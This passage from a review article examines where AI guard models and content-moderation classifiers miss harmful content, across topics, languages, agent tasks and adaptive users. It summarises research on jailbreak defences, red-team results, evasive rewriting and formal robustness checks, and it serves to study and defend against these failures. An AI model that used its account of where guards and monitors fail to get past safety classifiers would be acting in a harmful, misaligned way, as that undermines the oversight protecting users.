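Random sampling can't supply these items. If 0.1% of posts are harmful and one in 10,000 of those is of a particular kind, finding 300 examples would take about three billion posts. Developers therefore write test items themselves or generate them with a language model. The bound then applies only to items like those in the test. If many of the items are near-copies of each other, the test is also effectively much smaller than its item count, because the rule assumes independent trials.

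### Gaps between topics

Guards can do much worse on some topics than on others, even when their average scores have levelled off. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 400 categories of risk from more than 150 policy documents, including social media rules, professional codes and laws. They used language models to generate more than 100,000 harmful and harmless examples. Their benchmark is unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard.

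On Instagram's rules, the 19 guards tested averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across all the social media rules, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the guards missed about half of the harmful items on average. The benchmark has only about 125 harmful items per category. By the 3/n rule, even a guard that caught every harmful item in a category could have a true miss rate of up to 2.4%.

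Different guards are weak on different topics. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful cybersecurity items, but only 3.4% of the items that broke the European Union's data protection law. Ai2's WildGuard caught 86% and 90% of them, respectively. Meta may never have meant its guard to enforce that law, so the low score doesn't necessarily show that the guard failed to learn its own policy, but the gap is the same for a company that has to comply with the law.

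Later versions of Llama Guard covered more topics. Between the first version and the fourth, average F1 across 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech, already a common category, peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Meta changed the underlying models as well as the training data, so the gains may not all come from better coverage.

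Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards aren't always better. In one of their examples, the one-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the eight-billion-weight version. But the smaller model's recall was between 44% and 53% on every set of rules. Half of the test items were harmful, so flagging items by coin toss would have given about the same recall and F1.

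Classifiers can also miss harmful requests that use specialist vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, and a classifier that has learned only the everyday meaning may allow a request to conceal one. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around them. On its 2,275 test items, WildGuard's F1 was 0.844 for prompts and 0.774 for replies, but only 0.628 for medical replies.

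The researchers trained their own guard on 56,653 examples, of which 19,907 came from the three fields. Its F1 was 0.933 on prompts and 0.927 on replies. When they retrained it without the specialist examples, F1 fell to 0.853 on prompts but only to 0.920 on replies. The guard could therefore learn most of what it needed from general examples, and Feldman's argument doesn't apply in that situation.

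The eight-point loss on prompts may overstate how much the guard learned about harm from the specialist examples. For both the training and test sets, Choi and colleagues used one procedure to make harmful prompts and another to make harmless ones, so the guard may have learned to recognise a difference in style. Three language models supplied the labels, and staff with banking experience checked only the financial ones.

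### Gaps between languages

Lenin and colleagues trained a guard on about 1.06 million conversations in 17 languages. They tested it on chatbot replies from 1,709 conversations, each in all 17 languages.

| Language | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 0.871 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 0.855 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.827 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 0.831 |
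| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 0.739 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 0.642 |

Each language had about 284 harmful replies, so the guard missed about 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. The conversations were the same and the training data included Hindi, so neither a difference in topics nor a complete lack of Hindi labels can explain the gap. The underlying model may be worse at Hindi, or the Hindi translations may be poor, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

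The labels may also be too strict. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the benchmark counts some harmless prompts as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, which makes miss rates look higher than they are. Lenin and colleagues used only the labels for replies, which they say match their own policy. Mistakes in the original labels would affect every language, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between English and Hindi.

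Other guard models have similar gaps. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on harmful prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. It caught 58.8% of the English prompts and 49.6% of those in the other languages.

Developers often translate English examples to fill gaps in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that developers now claim their guards cover as many as 119 languages, but much of the multilingual data is machine-translated from English. To avoid collecting data in every language, *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a guard on translations into 13 of them, one or two from each group.

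Translated examples contain the same kinds of harm as the English originals. They can teach a classifier how a known harm is expressed in Thai, but they don't include harms specific to Thailand. A translated test leaves out those harms too, so a classifier could score equally well in every language and still miss local harms.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules from 17 regional regulatory sources to build a benchmark of about 51,000 examples, which they generated directly in each of 13 language settings instead of translating. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time. With that much disagreement, the benchmark can't establish that a guard's miss rate is below 1%, however many examples it contains.

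### Gaps between formats

A guard can also miss a familiar harm in an unfamiliar format. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in an English guard they had trained on 478,532 chatbot replies. The guard was meant to check each reply as the chatbot wrote it and stop the chatbot when the text became harmful. But 98% of the harmful replies in the training data were harmful from the first word.

One test of the guard used 332 pairs of replies. Each pair answered the same prompt, but one reply turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. It had apparently learned to base its labels mostly on the prompt rather than the reply.

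After training the guard on nearly half a million examples, the researchers trained it further on a more varied set of 106,043 replies, including many that turned harmful partway through. They then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 on six public tests rose from 0.728 to 0.836, as the added training partly filled the gap left by the first set.

In the tests by Kang and colleagues, most guards were better at detecting harm in conversations than in single statements or instructions about code and cybersecurity, probably because a conversation provides more context.

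Current guards are much worse at flagging harmful tasks for AI agents, which can run commands and edit files. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four guards on 2,653 tasks whose steps look legitimate individually but together cause harm. The table shows how often each guard flagged a task after reading only the first step and after all the steps.

| Guard | First step only | All steps |
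|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 16.2% |

Low detection rates for the first step are reasonable, since that step may be harmless by itself. But the best guard missed 73% of the tasks even when it was given each one in full. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which has less than a tenth as many weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is training data rather than model size.

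The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment didn't change the training data. The guards read only the instructions for each task, not the agent's actions, so a guard that monitored those actions might catch more. All the tasks were harmful, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks these guards would flag.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, each presented in up to five formats: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a log of one agent's actions and a log of several agents working together. Besides learning the labels, the model learned to represent the same case similarly in every format and to avoid overconfidence.

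The guard was tested on agent logs with an unfamiliar layout and on two benchmarks that require it to apply a written policy. The table shows F1 for the original guard, a version that learned only the labels of the new data, and the full method.

| Test | Original guard | New data, labels only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs (ATBench) | 0.098 | 0.467 | 0.664 |
| Written policies (PolicyGuardBench) | 0.043 | 0.550 | 0.648 |
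| Written policies (DynaBench) | 0.567 | 0.655 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.236 | 0.557 | 0.687 |

The full method raised average F1 by 0.45, and training on the new data's labels alone accounted for 0.32 of that. This is direct evidence that the original guard lacked suitable examples and didn't need many. The guard's average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed.

The retrained guard's training data included synthetic agent logs, so agent logs weren't entirely new to it. The harms came from existing datasets, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method works for new kinds of harm. A developer can rewrite a known case in five formats, but for a new kind of harm they first have to find at least one example.

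## Inputs designed to evade the classifier

Someone trying to evade a classifier can change a blocked message and try again, and only one version has to get through. Error rates on a random sample of ordinary traffic don't show how well the classifier handles these repeated attempts.

If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful prompts and a user's attempts are independent, the user has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000). A user who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts, and can then share the successful prompt.

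Researchers therefore use a stricter measure called robust error. They fix a set of changes that an adversary may make to an item. Robust error is the share of items for which at least one of those changes leads to the wrong label. It can be close to 100% even when ordinary error is 1%, if an allowed change can turn almost any item into one of the rare items that the classifier mislabels.

### Why robustness can take more examples

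*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the two kinds of error in a model simple enough to solve. Each item has d features and one of two equally common labels, +1 or −1. Items labelled +1 are centred on θ and items labelled −1 on −θ, with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each feature. The vector θ has length √d, so its features are typically about 1 in size. The adversary may shift every feature of an item by up to ε.

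With 10,000 features, every feature of θ equal to 1 and a σ of 5, the noise in any one feature is five times the signal, yet a learner can classify well after a single example. It multiplies that example by its label, uses the result as weights, and labels each new item by the sign of its weighted sum. The signal contributes 1 per feature to this sum, or 10,000 in total. The noise has random signs and mostly cancels out, typically changing the sum by only about 2,500, so the sign is wrong for well under 1% of items. In general, one example is enough if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), where d is the number of features. Here d^(1/4) is 10.

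An adversary can stop the noise from cancelling. The learner's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. If the adversary shifts each of the 10,000 features by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the weighted sum, the sum falls by about 0.25 × 4 × 10,000 = 10,000. This removes the signal, so the learner gets about half of the attacked items wrong, even though each shift is only a twentieth of the noise in that feature.

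More examples help because averaging them makes the weights less noisy. With four examples, the same attack lowers the sum by only about 5,400, and the robust error falls below 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging works for shifts ε of up to 1/4 with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. In the example with 10,000 features, one example is still enough for shifts of up to 0.025. With 100 million features, √d is 100 times larger, but ordinary accuracy still takes only one example if the noise stays within its limit.

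No learning method can do much better. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as giving every item the same label. This bound assumes the noise is at its limit and θ is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. With few examples, the best estimate of θ is small in every feature, so the adversary can subtract it from items of one class and add it to items of the other. This removes any difference between the classes that a method could have learned from the examples. The same shifts work against every learning method, so the adversary doesn't need to know the classifier.

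How much extra data is needed depends on the kind of data, however. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need roughly √d examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1. Adding a similar step to a network also reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

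Image experiments agree with the theory that robustness takes more data. On SVHN, the collection of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks classified its training images correctly even under attack, but on new images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

### When more data widens the gap

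Adversarial training means training a model on the allowed version of each example that it handles worst. This usually makes the model somewhat worse on unaltered items than one trained ordinarily. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that this gap can widen as the training data grow. They compared the loss of ordinary and adversarially trained linear models on unaltered items, using data similar to Schmidt's.

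If a feature averages +1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones, an adversary who can shift it by more than 1 can make it useless. As examples accumulate, the adversarially trained model estimates the average more precisely and stops relying on the feature, while the ordinary model gets better at using it. The gap between the two models therefore grows with every added example.

If the adversary's limit is less than 1, the gap first grows and then shrinks towards zero. With noise of 5 and shifts of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the gap grows for at least the first 37 examples.

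The loss in this proof is a weighted sum rather than an error rate, so the result doesn't show how many extra mistakes the robust model makes. It does show that a developer can't always remove the extra loss that comes with robustness by collecting more of the same data.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a concept

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. For each class, such as cats, they studied the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. For most networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

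They used two methods to estimate the dimension of these sets for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values. The participation ratio roughly counts the directions with substantial variation. The two-nearest-neighbour method gives only a lower bound in high dimensions.

| Estimate | Natural images of a class | Ordinary network's set | Most robust networks' sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | About 10 | About 3,000 | About 250 |
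| Two-nearest-neighbour | About 20 | At least 500 | About 150 |

The paper's headline comparison of 3,000 dimensions with 20 takes each number from a different row, but the difference is also very large within either row. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's sets had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while natural images had roughly 20.

The images that a network classifies as cats with high confidence form a set that extends in almost every direction, so the set passes close to almost every image, including pictures of dogs. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to a set with d of the D possible dimensions is about (D − d)/6, plus a term for the set's limited size. For CIFAR-10, this squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for a set with all of them.

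Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to more than 70%. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, which were further from random images. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional sets produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

This is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. The sampling method also means that a high dimension and a short distance to the set are partly the same observation. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples stay close to random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions.

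### From images to text

These results don't give a label count for text classifiers. Pixel values can change by amounts too small to notice, but text changes by whole characters or words, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text has no agreed equivalent of shifting every feature by at most ε. A user also can't set a guard's activations one by one, so putting 4,096 activations into Schmidt's formula wouldn't give a meaningful count.

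Text is made of separate symbols, like the data in Schmidt's second model, but rounding doesn't help because changing a word is already a full-sized change. A user can also rewrite a whole message, a much larger change than the image experiments allow. But a rewritten prompt is useful to an attacker only if the chatbot still understands it and gives a harmful answer. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem with nonsense text, but leave this for future work.

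### Users who adapt to a moderation filter

People who post on social media also change what they write to stay within the rules. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model this as a game in which the platform sets a filter and users respond. A post is a point x, and a harmful trend is a direction e. A user gains attention by moving the post along the trend, but pays a cost for departing from what they originally wanted to say. The user publishes the version z that maximises

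(z·e if the filter allows z, otherwise 0) − c·‖z − x‖²

where c sets how costly changes are. Without a filter, the best choice is x + e/(2c).

For example, suppose posts lie on a line, with e equal to 1 and c equal to 0.5. Without a filter, every user moves their post by 1. Suppose the platform then blocks everything above 0.6. A user whose post starts at 0 moves it to 0.6 instead of 1. A user whose post starts at 1.2 moves it back to 0.6, because the gain of 0.6 exceeds the cost of 0.18. For a user whose post starts at 2, the cost of moving to 0.6 would be 0.98, which exceeds the gain, so they leave the post unchanged and the filter removes it.

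Posts therefore cluster near the filter's boundary. A classifier trained on limited labels tends to make its mistakes there, so strategic users could make a filter less accurate than it appears in tests on older posts.

The platform in this model wants to reduce how far users distort their posts, without blocking more than a set share of them. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that a sample of the following order is enough to estimate both quantities for every filter under consideration:

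[H²·(P + ln(1/δ)) + V] / ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in either estimate, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. V is the VC dimension of the filters. P is the pseudo-dimension (a version of the VC dimension for numerical outputs) of the reduction in distortion. H is an upper limit on that reduction.

For linear filters on d features, P is at most about d², ignoring logarithms. With 40 features, that is about 1,600, while V is at most 41. The bound on P grows much faster if the platform applies several linear rules at once. For three rules, it is about 6,561·d⁴, or 17 billion with 40 features. These are upper limits, so the real need could be far smaller.

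The theorem counts posts in their original form, together with each user's cost of changing them. The model has no true labels, so the theorem doesn't measure how many labels a classifier needs or how much harmful content it misses. A platform would struggle to collect the original posts and costs, since it usually sees only the published version. Even with this data, finding the best linear filter is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Ahmadi and colleagues tested an approximate method, but only on synthetic data.

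### Learning from one observed attack

A developer can also wait for an attack to succeed and then train the guard to recognise others like it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested this on six families of jailbreaks against three chatbots of the time. The researchers gave the defence one successful example from each family. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per family to write similar attacks with different harmful requests, and they retrained Llama Guard 2 on the results and harmless prompts.

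The retrained guard cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks from unseen variants of those families by a factor of more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless WildChat messages than before, probably partly because its training data also included harmless messages from WildChat.

Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the familiar and unfamiliar tests. With all 1,000 generated examples per family, this fell to about 1.3%. In the runs with fewer generated examples, Peng and colleagues repeated the data until the set was the same size, so extra training can't easily explain the improvement. The success rate was also about 40% lower when the strongest language model wrote the examples than when the weakest did, but the trend across models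 was uneven.

One example was enough here because a language model could generate other attacks from the same family. The smaller gain on variants shows that protection weakens as attacks become less like the observed example, and guards generally do worse on new attack prompts than on public ones. The attackers in this test also didn't adapt to the retrained guard. The approach depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

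### Robustness and false alarms

Anthropic tried to anticipate attacks instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in what they call a constitution. Language models generated training examples of each kind and rewrote them in many styles, including as jailbreaks. One classifier checked prompts and another checked replies as the chatbot wrote them.

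In a public test of a prototype, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, an unacceptably high rate.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. With these classifiers, the chatbot refused over 95% of attack prompts built with methods left out of training, compared with 14% without them.

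Some users encounter false alarms much more often than the average for real conversations suggests. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder graduate-level questions. In WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of messages in addition to the 3.6% that the chatbot already refused. The false alarms were therefore concentrated in questions that resemble forbidden content, as the theory of decision boundaries predicts.

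Classifiers trained on more examples caught substantially more attacks at the same false alarm rate, and rewriting those examples in more varied ways generally helped too. Including generated examples of permitted content improved robustness by over 40%, because the classifiers could separate permitted from harmful content more precisely. Larger classifiers tended to raise fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so some of the false alarms probably came from a limited understanding of chemistry.

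Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared four systems on weapons-related questions. It counted an attack as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives the number of such attacks, the share of real traffic refused and the computation used relative to the previous generation.

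| System | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

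The last system uses a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations to screen every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and then combines the two scores. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with the 0.073% that the same paper measured for the previous generation. This is a fairer comparison than with the 0.38% reported in 2025.

The newer system clearly uses less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of one or none. The target questions and rewards also changed between some tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

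Results like these also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks that worked across most questions.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the examples used for the separate classifiers and found that adding more didn't improve it. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, it did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the separate classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's.

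### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests with human attackers can't show that no successful attack exists. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematical guarantees instead. They trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. Each guard turns a text into a list of numbers, then uses a linear classifier to convert a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. The researchers analysed only the linear classifier.

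The check draws a multidimensional box around the lists of numbers for 10,000 toxic texts. The guard passes if every point in the box scores above the guard's threshold. The lowest score is always at a corner, so the check only needs to test that corner. To find it, the check takes the lower end of each number's range if that number's weight is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the first number ranges from 1 to 3, and the second from 0 to 4. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12, so the guard fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number ranged only from 0 to 1, the lowest sum would be 1 and the probability would be 0.73, so the guard would pass for the entire box.

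All three guards failed for every box, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes and a stricter threshold. This proves that each box contains points the guard would allow, but not that any text produces those points. The researchers can't convert a point back into text.

Some of the failures may not be mistakes. On held-out texts, GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56%, so it enclosed many harmless texts that the guard should allow. Llama's box enclosed only 23% of new toxic texts, so even if the guard had passed, the guarantee would not have covered most of them. BERT's smaller boxes had almost perfect precision, so its failures are more likely to be real mistakes.

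The researchers also fitted bell-shaped clusters to the toxic texts and calculated how much of each cluster scored above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%. These percentages apply to points drawn at random from the fitted clusters, but an attacker chooses a text deliberately and may pick one that such a draw would be very unlikely to produce.

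## Where working moderation systems miss, and whether the misses can be predicted

Operators can't test a classifier on every text a user might write, so they would like to predict which content it will miss and check that content more closely. A prediction has to identify the content before anyone tests the classifier on it. Explaining misses afterwards is much easier, because almost any missed post is unusual, indirect or similar to something allowed. For example, Dhara and Sheth found that the missed comments were mostly indirect or dependent on context. To show that these traits predict misses, someone would have to pick out such comments in a new sample before testing the classifier, then find that it misses them more often than the rest.

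A useful prediction of misses also has to narrow the search a great deal. At the error rates from the Civil Comments test, a site with 1,000 toxic comments in a million would miss 380 of them, or about one in every 2,500 of the roughly 967,000 comments it allowed. If a method ranked the allowed comments so well that the top 1% contained half of the misses, reviewers reading that 1% would still find only about one miss in every 50 comments.

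### Misses in real chatbot conversations

Anthropic has looked for misses in real use with Clio, a system that groups chatbot conversations by topic and summarises each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024, *Clio*) had a Claude model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

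Conversation groups with high ratings but few flags were likely to contain conversations the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy forbids such translations. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

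The last figure doesn't mean the classifiers missed 69% of harmful role-play, because some of those conversations may have been harmless. Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so any mistake in a rating would look like a classifier error. A miss also doesn't mean the user got a harmful answer, since the chatbot may have refused.

Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations and can reveal weaknesses nobody thought to test for. A developer who learns that a moderation system misses translations can then predict that it will miss new ones too. But Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

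### What platforms report under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template, which includes accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the self-reported figures from eight platforms.

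| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% even with a recall of 52% if less than about 1% of the content is forbidden. YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its automated systems catch almost no forbidden content from users but almost every forbidden ad. A gap that large is probably due at least partly to how YouTube counts.

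TikTok's figures suggest one way the counting can differ. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision in the table. TikTok can count only the violations that people or software found, so its "recall" is probably the share of known violations that software handled, which leaves out harmful videos that went unnoticed.

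Platforms using the template are also asked to report results in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could show where misses are most common. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave results by country instead.

The law leaves "accuracy" undefined, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. A platform may therefore report the share of its removals that it did not reverse on appeal. This is the easiest figure to produce because the platform already has the records, but it covers only removed content, so it does not measure misses. The platform could also improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. Meta's enforcement precision likewise covers only removals.

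User reports reveal more about misses. Let T be the number of correct removals, and let C be the number of items that a platform first left up and then removed after a user reported them. There were at least C misses, so

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes a million items and confirms 140,000 user reports of harmful content it missed. Even if every removal was correct, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This upper limit holds even if few users report harmful content, because unreported misses would only lower the true recall.

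The calculation has to include removals by every system that enforces the policy, or the ceiling will be too low. The reported items must also have broken the policy that applied when the platform first left them up. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present the theory but no results from a real platform.

A platform could calculate a ceiling for each language and kind of harm, and a low ceiling would prove that misses are common there. But if users rarely report some kind of harm, C stays small and the ceiling stays near 100% however much of that harm the classifier misses, so a high ceiling would not show that misses are rare.

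Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that this independent body accepted between April 2025 and March 2026, including complaints about content that platforms left online. In that period, the centre overturned 70% of the platform decisions it reviewed that had left reported hate speech up, according to the news article *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The share ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

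These figures show that hate speech against groups such as migrants and Roma can stay up even after someone has reported it. They are not miss rates, because users chose which decisions to dispute, and human moderators may have made some of those decisions.

### How Google found ads that its classifier had missed

Google has used similarity to known violations to search for ads that an existing classifier had missed. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for nudity and other sexual content in 400 million ad images from one month. Reviewing them all with a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations, or scored high enough on older models. They then removed duplicates and picked varied examples, which left about 400,000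 images, or 0.1% of the total.

A large model reviewed those images, and the system copied its labels to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The newly labelled violations also helped select candidates for the next round. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older classifier, with higher precision, so Qiao and colleagues report twice the recall. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of violations, because it is the same for both systems and cancels out.

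The older classifier found only half as many violations as the new system, so it must have missed at least half of those the new system found. The selection rules therefore predicted where some misses would be. But nobody reviewed a random sample of the other 99.9% of images, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations the rules missed. Qiao and colleagues also tested only one policy, on sexual images, which may resemble each other more than, say, fraudulent offers do.

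### Tests built around expected weak points

Researchers can also write test cases that they expect a classifier to get wrong. HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, brought this approach to hate speech. It has short test cases for each of 29 things a classifier should be able to handle, such as a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

XSTest pairs harmless but alarming prompts with harmful ones that resemble them. Hu used 100 prompts of each kind to test six general-purpose language models as moderators. Five of them missed none of the harmful prompts, despite the resemblance, but flagged between 21% and 97% of the harmless ones. Such false alarms had been predicted when XSTest was designed.

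Moderation systems also often confuse racist remarks with people's accounts of experiencing them. Both mention the same stereotypes, so a system may remove a post describing racism and leave a racist one. For *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues collected 2,000 subtly racist posts about Black people and 1,264 accounts of such racism, then trained several classifiers to tell the two apart. Older methods, which rely mostly on individual words and short phrases, were right 55 to 73% of the time. RoBERTa, a small language model that uses context, was right 95.4% of the time.

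A few thousand labels were therefore enough to separate posts that share much of their vocabulary. But the task was easier than real moderation because every post belonged to one of the two groups. The groups also differed in form. The word "why" pointed to a racist post, often a question about a stereotype, while "friend" and "manager" pointed to a story about something that had happened. The classifier might still mislabel a racist story or a victim's question.

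In a workshop, Black participants recognised racism in posts that other participants considered innocent, such as a question about whether Black people tan. If labellers mark such posts as harmless, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to miss them.

### Changing the policy while keeping the content the same

Most tests combine several reasons for forbidding content into one label. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four language models on three of these reasons separately, using the same texts for each. The first criterion forbids prominent offensive wording, the second forbids harmful intent by the writer, and the third forbids practical instructions or details that others could copy.

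The table shows recall for two of the models, first on the original combined labels and then on each criterion.

| Dataset | Model | Original labels | Offensive wording | Harmful intent | Practical instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 25% | 50% |
| Civil Comments | GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% | 33% | 75% |
| X-Sensitive | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
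| X-Sensitive | GPT-5.2 | 92% | 89% | 38% | 20% |
| OpenAI's moderation test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 87% | 80% | 43% |
| OpenAI's moderation test | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 94% | 90% | 67% |
| ToxicChat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 84% | 16% | 29% |
| ToxicChat | GPT-5.2 | 92% | 96% | 73% | 65% |

Both models nearly always caught offensive wording, but they often missed harmful intent and instructions. A model can therefore have high recall on combined labels and still often miss one kind of harm.

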